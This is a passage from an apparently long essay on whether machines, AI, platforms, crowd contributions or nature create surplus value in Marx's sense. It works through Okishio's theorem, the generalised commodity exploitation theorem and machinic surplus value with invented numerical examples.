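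Suppose the new version of the software, which cost $10m, raises revenue from advertisers by $100m. If advertisers have fixed budgets, they must have taken the $100m from newspapers and other platforms. Ross's description of a profit made at competitors' expense then fits this case much better than it fits the taxi company. But if the software shows people things they would never otherwise have found and bought, advertisers can pay the $100m out of extra sales, and no other platform has to lose anything. Either way, the $90m gain lasts only as long as rivals cannot match the software, so much of it looks like rent.

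### Machines that sell their own labour power

If machines create no surplus value because they are commodities, a machine that nobody owned might be different. In *Do Androids Dream of Surplus Value?*, the media scholar Atle Mikkola Kjøsen argues that a machine could create surplus value if it were able to sell its own labour power. Socialist Studies' *The Night Shift* cites the paper for a different point, that even sophisticated robots are what Marx called dead labour, meaning past work stored in a thing. This is true of robots that belong to firms.

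The claim depends on Marx's distinction between labour and labour power, the capacity to work. Cockshott and Renaud (2016) explain that Marx needed this distinction to show how fair exchanges could make one group immensely rich at the expense of another. A worker owns their labour power and sells it. A robot may have the same capacity to work, but it does not own that capacity, and somebody else receives the money for its use.

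Imagine two identical robot drivers. A taxi company rents one of them from its manufacturer for $200 a day. The other is legally a person, earns $200 a day, and has to spend it on electricity and repairs. Each brings in $250 after fuel and car costs. If Kjøsen is right, the rented robot passes on value but adds none, while the free one adds $250, of which $50 is surplus value.

It is odd that a change in the law could create value when nothing changes in the taxi, but anyone who thinks value is a social relation has to expect results like this. Marx's schoolmaster also becomes productive through a change of employer. The reply about strikes is more useful here. Wright was right that the ability to refuse work does not explain profit, but that ability may be part of what distinguishes a seller of labour power from a piece of equipment.

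A free machine might be easier to exploit than any human. If it could copy itself in seconds, the copies would compete for the same jobs, and their pay would soon fall to the cost of electricity. *Inhuman Power*, by Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, applies Marxist theory to AI more broadly. Khreiche notes in *Book Review* that one chapter takes seriously the prospect of AI with general abilities and of humans as a surplus species.

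By Kjøsen's criterion, intelligence alone does not enable a machine to create value. The models that speed up Anthropic's research belong to Anthropic, and the company keeps the money customers pay to use them. They count as hybrid capital by Wright's criterion, but however inventive they become, they are still constant capital by Kjøsen's.

### AI as fixed capital

In *Critiquing the New Autonomy of Immaterial Labour*, Steinhoff (2019) studied how companies make and use AI. He interviewed workers and managers in the industry and followed machine-learning systems through data preparation, model building and deployment. He found that companies produce AI as a commodity and that other firms use it as fixed capital, the part of constant capital that lasts through many rounds of production.

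Steinhoff challenges the autonomists, who would expect highly skilled AI workers to be unusually independent of their employers. He found that managers control these workers in much the same ways as in older industries, and that companies were automating AI work itself with a group of techniques called AutoML. Earlier automation usually required someone to work out what a skilled worker does and write it down as rules, but AutoML lets a machine take over part of the job without anyone stating the rules. He concludes that the autonomists have mistaken obsolescence for autonomy, because capital is becoming less dependent on workers rather than workers becoming less dependent on capital.

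In 2019 Steinhoff could describe this only as an early possibility, and METR's findings have since largely supported him. But he interviewed only a few people, none of them women or "ghost workers", the hidden workers who complete tasks that AI systems cannot yet do. Ghost workers matter to Marx's theory because a system that looks fully automatic may rely on a good deal of living labour.

Steinhoff gives good reason to think that firms treat AI like other machinery. But firms would buy, use and replace machinery in the same way whether or not it created value, so we cannot tell from their behaviour whether Marx was right to call it constant capital.

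### Profit in an economy with few workers

If machines create no value, replacing most workers with AI should eventually lower the rate of profit. Jacobin's *What Marx Can Tell Us About Artificial Intelligence* explains the reasoning with Marx's formula for that rate, s/(c + v). Suppose firms across the economy spend $100 in total, and surplus value equals wages. If they spend $20 on wages, the rate of profit is 20%. If they spend $2, it is 2%. For the rate to stay at 20% with $2 of wages, workers would have to produce ten times their wages in surplus value. With no wages, there would be no surplus value and no profit. Ross follows the economist Ernest Mandel in calling full automation "the absolute inner limit" of capitalism.

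This prediction is easier to test than most claims about the source of profit. If AI replaced most workers throughout the economy and average profits stayed high for a long time, it would be very hard to maintain that profit comes only from human labour. The profits of a single platform or AI company would not be enough to test the prediction, because Marx expected highly automated firms to draw surplus value from the rest of the economy. A general fall in profits would not prove him right either, since competition between firms that all owned the same cheap machines might be enough to eliminate their profits.

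## The theorem that any input can be called exploited

Marx argued that labour power is the only thing a capitalist can buy that is a source of "more value than it has itself". *On the Exploitation of Cotton, Corn and Labor* (2020) calls this argument the "theoretical and rhetorical heart" of *Capital*. In the 1960s economists turned part of the argument into a theorem. Others then found that the same theorem holds for inputs such as steel or computing time, much as Wright said critics could define a surplus in oil or corn.

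### Profit and unpaid hours

In 1963 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio published the result that profits are positive exactly when labour is exploited. Michio Morishima later named it the Fundamental Marxian Theorem. Labour is exploited in this technical sense when the goods that an hour's wage buys took less than an hour of labour to make, counting the labour at every stage. The theorem holds whether or not goods sell at their values.

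A small economy with two goods shows how the theorem works. Workers own only their ability to work, and an hour's wage buys 0.4 units of food.

| To make one unit of | Computing used | Food used | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 0.2 | none | 1 hour |
| Food | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 hour |

A unit of computing contains one hour of direct labour, plus the labour in the 0.2 units of computing that go into it. If it contains x hours, then x = 0.2x + 1, so x is 1.25. If a unit of food contains y hours, then y = 0.2 × 1.25 + 0.2y + 1, so y is 1.5625. The 0.4 units of food in an hour's wage therefore contain 0.625 hours of labour, and the other 0.375 hours are unpaid.

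Suppose both industries earn the same rate of profit and computing sells for $100 a unit. Food must then sell for $136.60, which makes the hourly wage $54.64. A unit of computing costs $74.64 to make, and a unit of food costs $101.96, so the rate of profit is 34% in both industries.

The theorem holds because profit adds a mark-up at every stage. A worker has to work 2.5 hours to buy a unit of food that contains only 1.5625 hours of labour. Without the mark-up, she would have to work only 1.5625 hours to buy it, and none of her labour would be unpaid. The mark-up disappears when the wage reaches 0.64 units of food an hour.

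For any number of goods, let A list the goods that each industry uses, L the hours it needs, and b the goods that an hour's wage buys. Labour values v satisfy v = vA + L. Prices p satisfy p = (1 + π)(pA + wL), where w = pb is the wage and π is the rate of profit. Okishio's theorem is that π > 0 if and only if vb < 1. Yoshihara (2016) uses this notation in *A progress report on Marxian economic theory*.

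### Computing in place of labour

Marxists took the theorem to show that exploited labour is the source of profit. Yoshihara (2006), in *Reexamination of the Marxian Exploitation Theory*, credits Brody, Bowles and Gintis, and Samuelson with noticing that the theorem does not show labour to be the only source. Their result, which John Roemer named the Generalised Commodity Exploitation Theorem, is that for any basic input, profits are positive exactly when that input is "exploited", meaning that making a unit of it uses up less than one unit of it. A basic input is one that every industry needs, directly or indirectly.

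To apply this to computing, we have to treat labour as produced by other goods. An hour of labour takes 0.4 units of food, and producing food takes computing. Let z be the units of computing contained in a unit of food. Making a unit of food uses 0.2 units of computing directly, 0.2 units of food as an ingredient and 0.4 units of food as the worker's wage, so z = 0.2 + 0.6z, which gives z = 0.5. Making a unit of computing uses 0.2 units of computing directly, and the worker's 0.4 units of food contain another 0.2. A unit of computing therefore takes only 0.4 units of computing to make, so computing is "exploited" too.

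At a wage of 0.64 units of food, a unit of food contains 1.25 units of computing. A unit of computing then contains 0.2 + 0.64 × 1.25 = 1 unit of computing. At this wage, the exploitation of computing, the exploitation of labour and profit all disappear. The last column of the table shows what happens if better software halves the labour needed to make food.

| | Wage of 0.4 food | Wage of 0.64 food | Wage of 0.4 food, better software |
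|---|---|---|---|
| Labour in an hour's wage | 0.625 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Computing in a unit of computing | 0.4 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Food in a unit of food | 0.7 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rate of profit | 34% | 0% | 67% |

The three measures reach 1 together because they all describe the same physical surplus. Suppose the economy makes 100 units of computing and 400 units of food in 500 hours. Production uses up all the computing and 80 units of the food. At the lower wage, the workers receive 200 units of food, which leaves 120 for the owners.

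Those 120 units contain 187.5 hours of labour, which is exactly the unpaid part of the 500 hours. They also contain 60 units of computing, which is exactly the "unpaid" part of the 100 units used up, since each of those took only 0.4 units to make. A Marxist and a believer in the creative power of computers could each account for the whole surplus without making an arithmetic mistake.

### Basic inputs and workers' food

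The theorem can fail for inputs that are not basic. Suppose someone also grows roses, using an hour of labour and 0.1 roses for each new rose, and neither the workers nor the other industries need roses. A rose then contains 0.1 roses whatever the wage is, so roses would count as "exploited" even at a wage that left no profit. In *Exploitation and productiveness*, Veneziani and Yoshihara (2009) prove the theorem for basic inputs and give a similar counterexample for non-basic ones.

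Computing time is probably basic in a modern economy, but a platform's ranking algorithm may not be, since farms and power stations could run without it. Running an algorithm does not use it up, so it is also unclear what a unit of it would be.

Tadasu Matsuo objected that labour and computing differ because labour values depend only on methods of production, whereas the computing in a unit of food depends partly on what workers eat, which is social. He constructed an economy in which one good is "exploited" although labour is not and there is no profit. Veneziani and Yoshihara reply that this economy could not survive. An hour's wage in it contains 2.4 hours of labour, so workers would have to consume more than they could produce. Some goods also contain negative amounts of the "exploited" good, which makes no physical sense. They add that methods of production are social too, because capitalists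 choose them.

Their reply defeats the counterexample, but Matsuo is right that it is strange to treat a worker's food as an input to computing, like electricity, because a strike can raise the wage but cannot change how much electricity a machine needs. This difference may matter a great deal to politics and ethics. It does not make the inference from profit to labour valid, because every economy that can feed its workers and replace its materials still passes both tests or fails both.

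### Why profit does not reveal its source

The better software in the table raises the rate of profit from 34% to 67%. It seems natural to credit the software with the increase, but a Marxist can also call it relative surplus value, because the labour in an hour's wage falls from 0.625 to 0.375 hours. Both descriptions fit the facts, and so does the claim that owners are exploiting computing more intensely than before.

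Profit could also disappear without any change in the wage. If making a unit of computing took 0.8 units of computing instead of 0.2, a wage of 0.4 units of food would use up the whole net output. Wages and technology both affect whether there is a surplus, so it makes little sense to ask which of them produces it.

The existence of a surplus therefore does not by itself show that labour is its source, or that an algorithm is. Anyone who credits the invented platform's $400m profit to its employees, users or software needs a further argument for choosing that input, beyond the existence of the profit.

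It makes more sense to ask what keeps the wage at 0.4 units of food when the economy could afford 0.64. The theorem takes the wage as given. Chinnock, Veneziani and Yoshihara (2024) argue in their survey of this research, *Axiomatic Marxian Exploitation Theory*, that competition alone cannot explain the low wage, because capital accumulates and tends to become abundant, which would eventually eliminate profit. They think employers' greater power must help to keep wages down. If so, an explanation of profit has to include a theory of power, which neither theorem provides.

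### Shares of social labour

Yoshihara and Veneziani (2011) propose a different way to restore labour's special place in *Exploitation of Labour and Exploitation of Commodities*. They argue that the problem lies in the usual definition of exploitation, which describes the efficient use of an input and leaves out relations between people. They start instead from the New Interpretation of Marx, which Gérard Duménil and Duncan Foley each developed independently in the 1970s.

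Foley explains the idea in an interview with Calnitsky and Clegg (2023), *Reconstructing the labour theory of value*. He treats the money value of a society's net output, which is what it produces minus what it uses up, as equivalent to all the labour its workers did. Someone whose income buys 1% of this output commands 1% of the society's labour. Yoshihara and Veneziani define a worker as exploited if she contributes more labour than her income commands.

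In the two-good economy, net output is 320 units of food. Workers do all 500 hours of labour and earn 200 units, or 62.5% of the total, so they command 312.5 hours. The owners do no work and command the other 187.5 hours. If the wage were 0.64 units an hour, the workers would earn all 320 units and command all 500 hours, so exploitation and profit would both be zero.

Yoshihara and Veneziani then apply the same definition to other inputs. A person is exploited in computing if she supplies more computing than her share of income commands. At the higher wage the owners supply all 100 units of computing and receive nothing, so they are exploited in computing even though profit is zero. The link between exploitation and profit therefore holds for labour but not for computing.

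The New Interpretation also works better for processes that make several goods at once. Chinnock and colleagues give an example in which an hour's work yields two units of one good and one unit of another. The worker receives one unit of each, and the owner keeps the remaining unit. The owner makes a profit, but no available process could make the worker's two units in less than an hour, so she is not exploited on Morishima's definition. If the two goods have the same price, her wage is two-thirds of the income, so on the New Interpretation she commands 40 minutes of labour for each hour she works. Platforms are also joint producers, since the same process entertains users and assembles an audience for advertisers.

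The result can depend on what the owners buy, which is a drawback. Suppose the 500 hours produce 250 units of each good, so that net output is 200 units of food and 150 of computing. The workers still eat 200 units of food, but at the prices given earlier this is now 64.6% of the income. An hour's wage then commands 0.646 hours instead of 0.625, although the workers work and eat as much as before.

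### What makes labour special

Yoshihara and Veneziani's result is correct but less surprising than it first appears. Income in their model divides into wages and profits. Workers supply all the labour, so they are exploited in labour, meaning they command less of it than they supply, exactly when some income goes to profits. By the same reasoning, owners supply all the computing and are, as a group, exploited in computing exactly when some income goes to wages. At a wage of 0.4, for example, workers command 62.5 units of computing and supply none, which makes them the exploiters in computing.

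The two cases mirror each other. The exploitation of labour coincides with profit only because profit is the income of people who supply something other than labour, so the link is close to a matter of definition. *Profits and Exploitation* (Yoshihara and Veneziani, 2011) acknowledges that Marxian economists treat the Fundamental Marxian Theorem as a postulate and widely reject definitions of exploitation that do not preserve it. That is a reasonable way to choose a definition, but economists who choose one because it preserves the link with profit cannot then use the link as evidence that labour is the source of profit.

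The reason for choosing labour must come from outside the theorem, most obviously from ethics. An hour of work uses up an hour of somebody's life, and an hour of computing does not. Foley distinguishes between exploiting a person, which means unfairly taking something that belongs to her, and exploiting a resource such as a deposit of ore, which means putting it to use. An owner can exploit a worker in both senses but can exploit computing only in the second. On this view labour is special because of how people treat one another, not because it has a physical power that machines lack.

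Roemer doubted that even the ethical argument needs to measure labour. In *Should Marxists be Interested in Exploitation?* (Roemer, 1985), he proposed defining exploitation by the effects of an unjust distribution of productive assets. One of his tests asks how people would fare if they left the economy with an equal share of its assets. Suppose the two-good economy has five workers and one owner, each able to work 100 hours. If the workers left with five-sixths of the computing and food used in production, they could make 267 units of food in 417 hours, instead of earning 200 units for 500 hours. The owner could make 53 units in 83 hours, instead of receiving 120 for no work. The workers would be better off and the owner worse off, so the workers are exploited by this test, which does not require calculating labour values.

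Roemer later gave labour a larger role. Veneziani and Yoshihara (2018), in *The theory of exploitation as the unequal exchange of labour*, quote his remark that "the expenditure of effort is characteristically associated with exploitation". This seems to describe correctly what people usually object to. Inequality between two landlords' estates does not provoke the same complaint as a landlord who lives on rent while his tenants work long hours.

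Measuring shares of labour can also be useful without any theory of where profit comes from. Girardi, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Exploitation*, derive an index of how intensely each person is exploited that accounts for both income and working time. In American data, they find that inequality in exploitation has grown more than income inequality since 1975.

The New Interpretation is less useful for explaining the profit of a single company. Foley says a firm's profit can differ sharply from the unpaid labour of its own workers, and mentions landowners who collect rent without employing anyone. His theory is therefore compatible with both Tonak's view that platform employees create most of Facebook's profit and Robinson's view that workers elsewhere do.

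Under this definition, even the platform's employees may not be exploited. If net income across the whole economy were $60 for each hour worked, the invented platform's employees, who earn about $83 an hour, would command about 1.4 hours of labour for each hour of their own. They would be exploiters unless their skill made each hour count for more than that. The definition cannot settle whether users are exploited either, because applying it to them requires first deciding whether scrolling is labour.

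### Production without labour

Yoshihara and Veneziani assume that nobody can produce anything without some labour. To see how much depends on this assumption, suppose that automation cuts the labour needed for a unit of either good from one hour to 0.01 hours, while the hourly wage stays at 0.4 units of food. Making 100 units of computing and 400 of food now takes five hours of labour. The workers earn two units of food, and the owners keep 318.

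Both theorems still hold. The rate of profit rises to about 334%, whereas the argument that automation lowers it depends on surplus value staying equal to wages. If labour is the source of the surplus, five hours of work now account for 318 units of food, compared with 120 units for 500 hours before. Marx could reply that the 318 units contain slightly less than five hours of labour, so the workers create far less value than before. That is consistent, but it means surplus value can almost vanish while the owners' physical surplus more than doubles.

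If the last five hours disappeared too, the owners would have all 320 units. A unit of computing would still take only 0.2 units of computing to make, so computing would remain "exploited", but there would be no labour left to exploit. Under the New Interpretation, everyone would command a share of zero hours. In Chinnock and colleagues' statement of the link, profit is positive exactly when every employed person without property is exploited. With nobody employed, the second half would be trivially true, whether or not there was any profit.

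Whether the owners could sell the 320 units at a profit would depend on competition and on who could afford them. The Fundamental Marxian Theorem assumes that production needs labour, so it cannot support the prediction that full automation would end profit.

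## Value from connections between people and machines

If we cannot tell from the existence of a surplus whether labour or computing produced it, one response is to stop looking for a single source. Jernej Markelj and Claudio Celis Bueno, media scholars at the University of Amsterdam, argue that a surplus arises when people, machines and other things are connected, and that none of them produces it alone.

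### The argument

The case that Markelj and Celis Bueno make in *Machinic agency and datafication* has four steps:

1. Marx ties labour to conscious intention, and so to human beings.
2. Much of what platforms capture bypasses conscious intention.
3. The capacity to act lies in connections between human and nonhuman things, which combine and amplify what each can do.
4. Therefore platforms exploit these connections as well as human effort.

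They call the capacity in the third step machinic agency. The word "machinic" comes from Deleuze and Guattari, for whom a machine can be biological or social as well as technical. A cyclist is a simple example, since she travels faster than she could on foot and the bicycle would not move without her.

The first step fairly describes Marx's account of useful labour, which has an aim, but value in his theory depends on labour time. The second step is easy to accept, because phones record a lot while their owners are asleep. Marx could agree that unintended traces help a platform make money and class them with wind and water, which also help production but have no aim. The first two steps therefore do not show that he overlooked anything.

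The argument's third step only needs to mean that what a thing can do depends on what it is connected to, which hardly anyone would deny. The step could also be read as saying that things have no capacities until something connects them, but this is much harder to believe, because a bicycle in a shed already has wheels that can turn.

Whether the conclusion follows depends on which of Foley's two senses of "exploit" it uses. If the word means putting connections to use, the conclusion follows easily. If it means taking unfair advantage of them, the argument needs another premise, because nobody can treat a connection unfairly the way an employer can treat a worker.

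### Machinic surplus value in Deleuze and Guattari

The idea of machinic surplus value comes from *Anti-Oedipus*, which Deleuze and Guattari wrote in the early 1970s. They were responding to the French writer Maurice Clavel, who had asked Marxist economists how human labour could still be the basis of capitalist production if machines did more and more of the work while people merely stood beside them. Marxists could point out that firms also work their employees harder and buy their equipment more cheaply. Deleuze and Guattari answer that these effects depend on a surplus that constant capital produces. They call it machinic surplus value and distinguish it from the human surplus value of variable capital, which it supplements.

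Deleuze and Guattari do not think that invention alone produces machinic surplus value. A firm adopts a new technique only if it expects lower costs to raise its profit. The effect on profit depends on the rest of the firm, its market and its finance. Deleuze and Guattari mention the combination of the steam engine and textile machinery in the early nineteenth century. A steam engine is worth far more to a mill that has machines for it to drive. They conclude that machinic surplus value depends directly on capital, not on science and technology. *Surplus-Value of Code, Surplus-Value of Flow and Machinic Surplus-Value*, a Brazilian article on their theory, places it between the market and technical innovation, as human surplus value lies between capital and labour.

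Deleuze and Guattari also want to redefine surplus value. Marx subtracts the spinner's wage from the value the spinner adds, which leaves three shillings. Deleuze and Guattari argue that this subtraction is impossible because wages and capital are different kinds of money. Wages buy goods, whereas the credit that banks create determines what firms can produce. They call measuring both in one unit "a pure fiction, a cosmic swindle", like measuring the distances between galaxies in metres.

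The comparison weakens their argument, because astronomers can state those distances in metres, even though the numbers are long. Likewise, the invented platform's accountants can easily subtract $300m of wages from $1,000m of revenue. A bank that can lend $300m has a power that 2,000 employees with $150,000 each do not, but the sums can still be compared.

Celis Bueno and Markelj (2024), in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models*, read the passage in more modern terms, as describing a shift from exploiting human labour to exploiting the relations between machines of every type, caused by the growing digitalisation of production. The example of the steam engine gives this reading some support. But Deleuze and Guattari write in the same passage that human surplus value "remains decisive", even in highly industrialised sectors. They thought machinic surplus value added to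 human surplus value rather than replacing it.

### Hörl and the exploitation of relationality

Celis Bueno and Markelj connect the idea with the work of Erich Hörl, a German media theorist who writes of the "exploitation of relationality". In his introduction to *General Ecology* (Hörl and Burton, 2017), Hörl argues that relations come before the things they relate. For example, no one is a buyer or a seller until there is a sale. Digital technology multiplies such relations and controls them by reducing them to "calculable, rationalizable, exploitable ratios". A friendship, for instance, becomes a number used to predict whether one person will click on the other's posts.

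Hörl thinks that power used to come from owning the means of production and now comes from owning the means to capture and modify relations. This change is smaller than it sounds, because the invented platform's ranking software not only captures and modifies relations but is also equipment that the company paid for and uses to make a profit. A Marxist can accept Hörl's description of the software and still call it a means of production.

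### Why this does not make machines workers

This theory differs from the claim that machines are workers too. Celis Bueno and Markelj reject that claim, writing that machines do not simply become sources of "human-like" surplus value. Anyone who thinks that machines are workers would credit the profit of Wright's robot taxi to the robot, and could in principle count the robot's hours as Marx counts the driver's.

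In Celis Bueno and Markelj's view, the surplus is the extra that a taxi, whether driven by a robot or a person, can earn once a dispatch system connects it to a map and to passengers' phones. It belongs to neither the robot nor the driver. Ranking software produces no surplus without users, nor does an engineer without a computer. The theory does not imply that anyone owes a machine wages. Celis Bueno and Markelj also criticize predictions of a superintelligent machine with a will of its own, because these predictions still take the human mind as the model of agency.

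### A recommendation that nobody requested

Suppose a woman on a train has been watching cooking clips on her phone. The app then recommends a 25-minute film about repairing clocks, a subject she has never searched for. The platform's model predicts what people will watch from records of past viewing, and many strangers who liked the same clips went on to watch the film. The phone's location and motion sensors indicate a long train journey, so the model selects the film instead of a three-minute clip. She watches it, and the platform earns money from the advertisements.

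Nobody involved intended this result. The strangers wanted to watch a film, the engineers who built the model have never heard of it, and the woman wanted to pass the time. The phone took its readings without her deciding that it should. In *Vectoral Agents*, Markelj and Celis Bueno (2025) extend the list of contributors to data centres, content moderators in poorer countries, and mines in Chile or Zimbabwe that supply lithium for batteries.

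Some invented figures illustrate what amplification by connection could mean here. They give the advertising revenue from 1,000 recommendations when the platform uses different combinations of the strangers' clicks, the model and the sensors.

| What the platform uses | Revenue | Gain over a random video |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (a random video) | $2 | none |
| Clicks (a list of popular videos) | $4 | $2 |
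| Model | $2 | none |
| Sensors | $2 | none |
| Clicks and sensors | $4 | $2 |
| Model and sensors | $3 | $1 |
| Clicks and model | $8 | $6 |
| Clicks, model and sensors | $12 | $10 |

Used separately, the three inputs would add a total of only $2, all of it from the clicks. Together they add $10, so $8 of the gain exists only because the platform connects them.

Fuchs would credit the gain to the hours that the woman and the strangers spent watching, and Tonak to the employees who wrote the model. Neither view follows from the figures. The platform would lose $9 without the clicks, $8 without the model and $4 without the sensors. These losses add up to $21, more than twice the gain, so they cannot be shares of it. Markelj and Celis Bueno can reasonably say that looking for one source leaves out most of what happened.

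### Actor-network theory

Actor-network theory, which the French sociologist Bruno Latour and others developed from the 1980s, also treats agency as shared between people and things. An actor is anything that makes a difference to what happens, so both a speed bump and the driver who slows down for it are actors. On the train, the woman and her phone's motion sensor would be actors too.

Markelj and Celis Bueno argue that their own concept, machinic agency, is preferable to actor-network theory because it removes two distinctions instead of one. Both theories give up the division between humans and nonhumans. Machinic agency is also meant to overcome the opposition between mechanism, which explains activity by the way parts push on one another, and vitalism, which credits living things with a force of their own. Overcoming that opposition may matter to philosophers of biology, but it makes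 no difference to the $10, and a follower of Latour could accept every figure in the table.

Celis Bueno and Markelj's concern with power is more relevant. They warn that a theory which blurs the line between people and technology but ignores inequalities of power could serve those who want to control both. Couldry (2020), in *Recovering critique in an age of datafication*, likewise asks whether Latour's approach suits critical work on data. A list of actors that includes both the woman and the company does not show that only the company can change the model.

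A follower of Latour could reply that this inequality can also be traced through the network, by asking who has access to the model and who depends on it. Machinic agency may not explain the inequality any better on its own. The company can change the model because it owns it, and a description of how clicks and sensors amplify each other does not mention ownership. Deleuze and Guattari can explain the company's position because they kept Marx's concept of capital.

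### The missing unit of measure

Marx's theory is hard to apply to platforms, but it has a unit of value, the hour of socially necessary labour, whereas machinic surplus value has none. Deleuze and Guattari accept this, and add that human surplus value cannot be measured either. Guattari later wrote of machinic time replacing human time. As Celis explains in *The Machinic Temporality of Metadata*, Guattari meant that companies still exploit people's time, but that time can no longer serve as a general measure of value.

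Celis (also Celis Bueno) looks for a replacement in Pasquinelli's suggestion that metadata, or information about information, now measures the value of social relations. But metadata has no common unit, so there is no reason to add different kinds together. One record might show that 40,000 people watched the film after a cooking clip, and another that a phone travelled 60 kilometres.

Money would be a better candidate, since the table already shows an $8 gain from connection. A method that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s can even divide the whole $10 among the inputs. Suppose the platform adds the clicks, the model and the sensors one at a time. Six orders are possible, and each input's share is the average value it adds across all six. The shares are $5 for the clicks, $3.50 for the model and $1.50 for the sensors.

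These shares add up correctly, but they depend on what counts as one input. If the location and motion sensors are useless without each other, the method gives them about $2.17 together when they are counted separately and $1.50 when they are counted as one input, although the phone is the same. The method can also be used only for the causal question, not to determine who created value in Marx's sense or who deserves the money.

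Hörl would reject the whole calculation. He objects to this kind of mathematics because it starts with separate things and then relates them, whereas he thinks the relations come first. The trouble with the two sensors gives him some support. He could add that platforms themselves put a price on connections, and that their critics should not imitate them. This position is consistent, but it has a serious drawback, because without any measure nobody can say whether platforms exploit relations more than they did ten years ago, or whether one platform is worse than another.

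### Usefulness and value

In the chapter of *Capital* on cooperation, Marx observes that a dozen people working together produce far more than a dozen working alone. The employer pays for twelve separate workers and gets the benefit of combining them for nothing. But for Marx, their day contains the same number of labour hours either way, so cooperation yields more use-values with less labour in each.

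He could treat the clock film in the same way. The clicks, the model and the sensors together produce a recommendation that is more useful to the woman and to advertisers, but that does not mean they have produced any value. From Marx's point of view, the theory of machinic surplus value wrongly treats a source of wealth as a source of value.

Celis Bueno and Markelj can answer that they are not confused, because they reject Marx's definition of surplus. They write that surplus should now be understood as the amplification that connections produce, rather than as labour time. They are free to use the word this way, but then they and Marx are answering different questions, and they still have to explain how amplification turns into profit.

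A useful connection does not always make money for the company that arranges it. As with better ranking software, the platform can keep the $10 only while rivals cannot arrange the same connection, so the profit looks much like rent. Hörl's remark about owning the means of capture helps here if we read it as describing who receives the gain, not how value arises.

### Who is wronged

Marx's spinner can complain about his six unpaid hours, but it is much less clear who has a complaint in the train example. The woman got a film she enjoyed, and the motion sensor has no interests. The strangers had already watched the film for their own reasons, and they lost nothing when the platform used their clicks again.

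Hörl might reply that the relations themselves are harmed when companies turn them into ratios. A friendship can get worse if each person starts posting to suit the ranking software. But it is the friends who lose something, and we can describe their loss without supposing that a relation can be wronged. Hörl himself warns against romanticising relations, and some, such as the relation between a gambler and a betting app, would be no loss.

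A more promising answer starts from Celis Bueno and Markelj's distinction between enabling and disabling connections. They think that our dealings with technology shape what we can do, and they want technology that enables people to do more. By this standard, a recommendation would wrong the woman if it left her less able to direct her own life, for example by keeping her awake until two every night. The standard does not require counting anyone's labour, and it applies to people who never post anything.

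It also changes the theory's conclusion. By this standard, a platform wrongs people by disabling them, not by capturing the surplus. If the film enabled her to repair her grandmother's clock, the platform did her no wrong, even though it kept the whole $10. Someone who thinks the platform should share its gains needs another argument, such as that the strangers together made something valuable and have no say in its use.

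Celis Bueno and Markelj's concept of agency makes it harder to say who is responsible. They deny that people alone determine what they do. They prefer the term "machinic surplus value" to Shoshana Zuboff's better-known "behavioural surplus" because her theory still assumes that people would act freely if technology did not interfere. *Vectoral Agents* treats assigning merit and blame to individuals as a technique of power. That may be true when a platform blames a user for her own scrolling. But the platform could argue just as fairly that the harm came from millions of clicks, a model and a phone. Their best reply is that agency may be widely shared, but the company can switch off the recommendation, and that control is reason enough to hold it responsible.

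### Moore on the unpaid work of nature

The environmental historian Jason W. Moore also counts contributors other than human beings, but he keeps more of Marx's theory. According to Nelson's (2016) review of his book *Capitalism in the Web of Life*, Moore starts from the feminist argument that wage labour depends on the unpaid work, done mostly by women, of feeding and raising workers. He adds the unpaid "work/energy" of forests, rivers and soils, which supply industry with cheap food, energy and raw materials. He calls the law of value "a law of Cheap Nature".

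Moore argues in The Occupied Times' *Endless Accumulation, Endless (Unpaid) Work?* that capitalism appropriates nature to "advance labour productivity". In his theory, nature creates no value itself, but fertile soil makes workers' food cheaper, which raises relative surplus value just as better machines do. Moore can therefore explain why unpaid contributions matter to profit while keeping labour time as the measure of value, which Markelj and Celis Bueno cannot do.

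Douglas (2019), in *A Geology of the General Intellect*, applies Moore's argument to digital media and criticises the autonomists for treating online work as immaterial. Douglas quotes an estimate that watching YouTube for ten minutes emits one gram of carbon dioxide. At that rate, the invented platform's 2 billion user hours would emit 12,000 tonnes a year. A charge of $100 a tonne would cost the company $1.2m, or 0.3% of its profit. The estimate is rough and leaves out metal mining, but even if the true cost were ten times as high, unpaid climate damage would explain only a small part of the $400m profit.

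Moore's use of the word "work" is also questionable. A river that turns a wheel and a mother who cooks supper are both unpaid, but the mother could be doing something else, gets tired, and can refuse. Calling both of them unpaid workers makes either the river seem wronged or the mother seem like a natural resource, which is the attitude feminists were objecting to.

### Battistoni on free gifts

In *Free Gifts* (2025), the political theorist Alyssa Battistoni asks why capitalism does not pay for what nature contributes. The title comes from Marx's remark that these contributions appear under capitalism as a free gift to capital. Capitalism puts no price on many things it depends on, despite its reputation for turning everything into a commodity. According to the New Books Network, Battistoni treats this as an economic puzzle about why so much of nature has not become a commodity, rather than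 a moral question about whether it should.

LPE Project's *When Nature Is Worthless* describes her target as the impersonal pressure of the market, not the motives of particular people, and she does not blame ignorance or greed. It also notes that she offers no general theory of nature's value. The Nation (2026) adds that, in her account, capitalism depends on leaving nature unvalued and has not simply overlooked its worth.

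Marx's example of the waterfall helps show how this can happen. However useful the water is, the manufacturer pays for it only because the landowner can keep him away from it.

The same reasoning explains why the platform pays nothing for the strangers' clicks. If any one of them refused to be recorded, the pattern would survive and the platform would lose almost nothing. Together they could withhold the pattern, but no one owns it or can bargain for them all. The platform, however, can keep advertisers away from its audience until they pay, so it can charge for the results of a pattern it collected for free.

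Battistoni's discussion of matsutake mushrooms suggests a further parallel. Independent pickers gather these mushrooms in forests, and some writers have seen such trades as the beginnings of a world beyond capitalism. Gottlieb (2026) explains that Battistoni draws the opposite conclusion. For material reasons, firms cannot fully control the natural processes involved, so they leave the pickers to organise themselves and buy the mushrooms instead of running the forest.

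Platforms may leave people to make their own friends and jokes for a similar reason, since no manager could order 10 million people to find one another interesting. That would explain why so much activity on a platform looks free and unplanned even though a company profits from it. The parallel is incomplete, because the pickers are paid and ranking software interferes with friendships far more than a mushroom buyer interferes with a forest. But it accounts for the missing payment without assuming that the connections create value, so it seems a better explanation than machinic surplus value.

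## Crowd-sourced production

Crowd-sourced production is output that a company or community assembles from small contributions by many people, many of whom are paid little or nothing. It is a good test for theories of value because much of it, such as labelling 2,000 photographs of traffic lights, is plainly work, whereas it is debatable whether an evening on Facebook counts as labour.

| Kind | Pay for the contribution | Who controls the result |
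|---|---|---|
| Paid microtasks, such as labelling images | A small fee per task | The client |
| Volunteer editing of Wikipedia | None | Anyone may reuse the text |
| Volunteer moderation of Reddit | None | Reddit |
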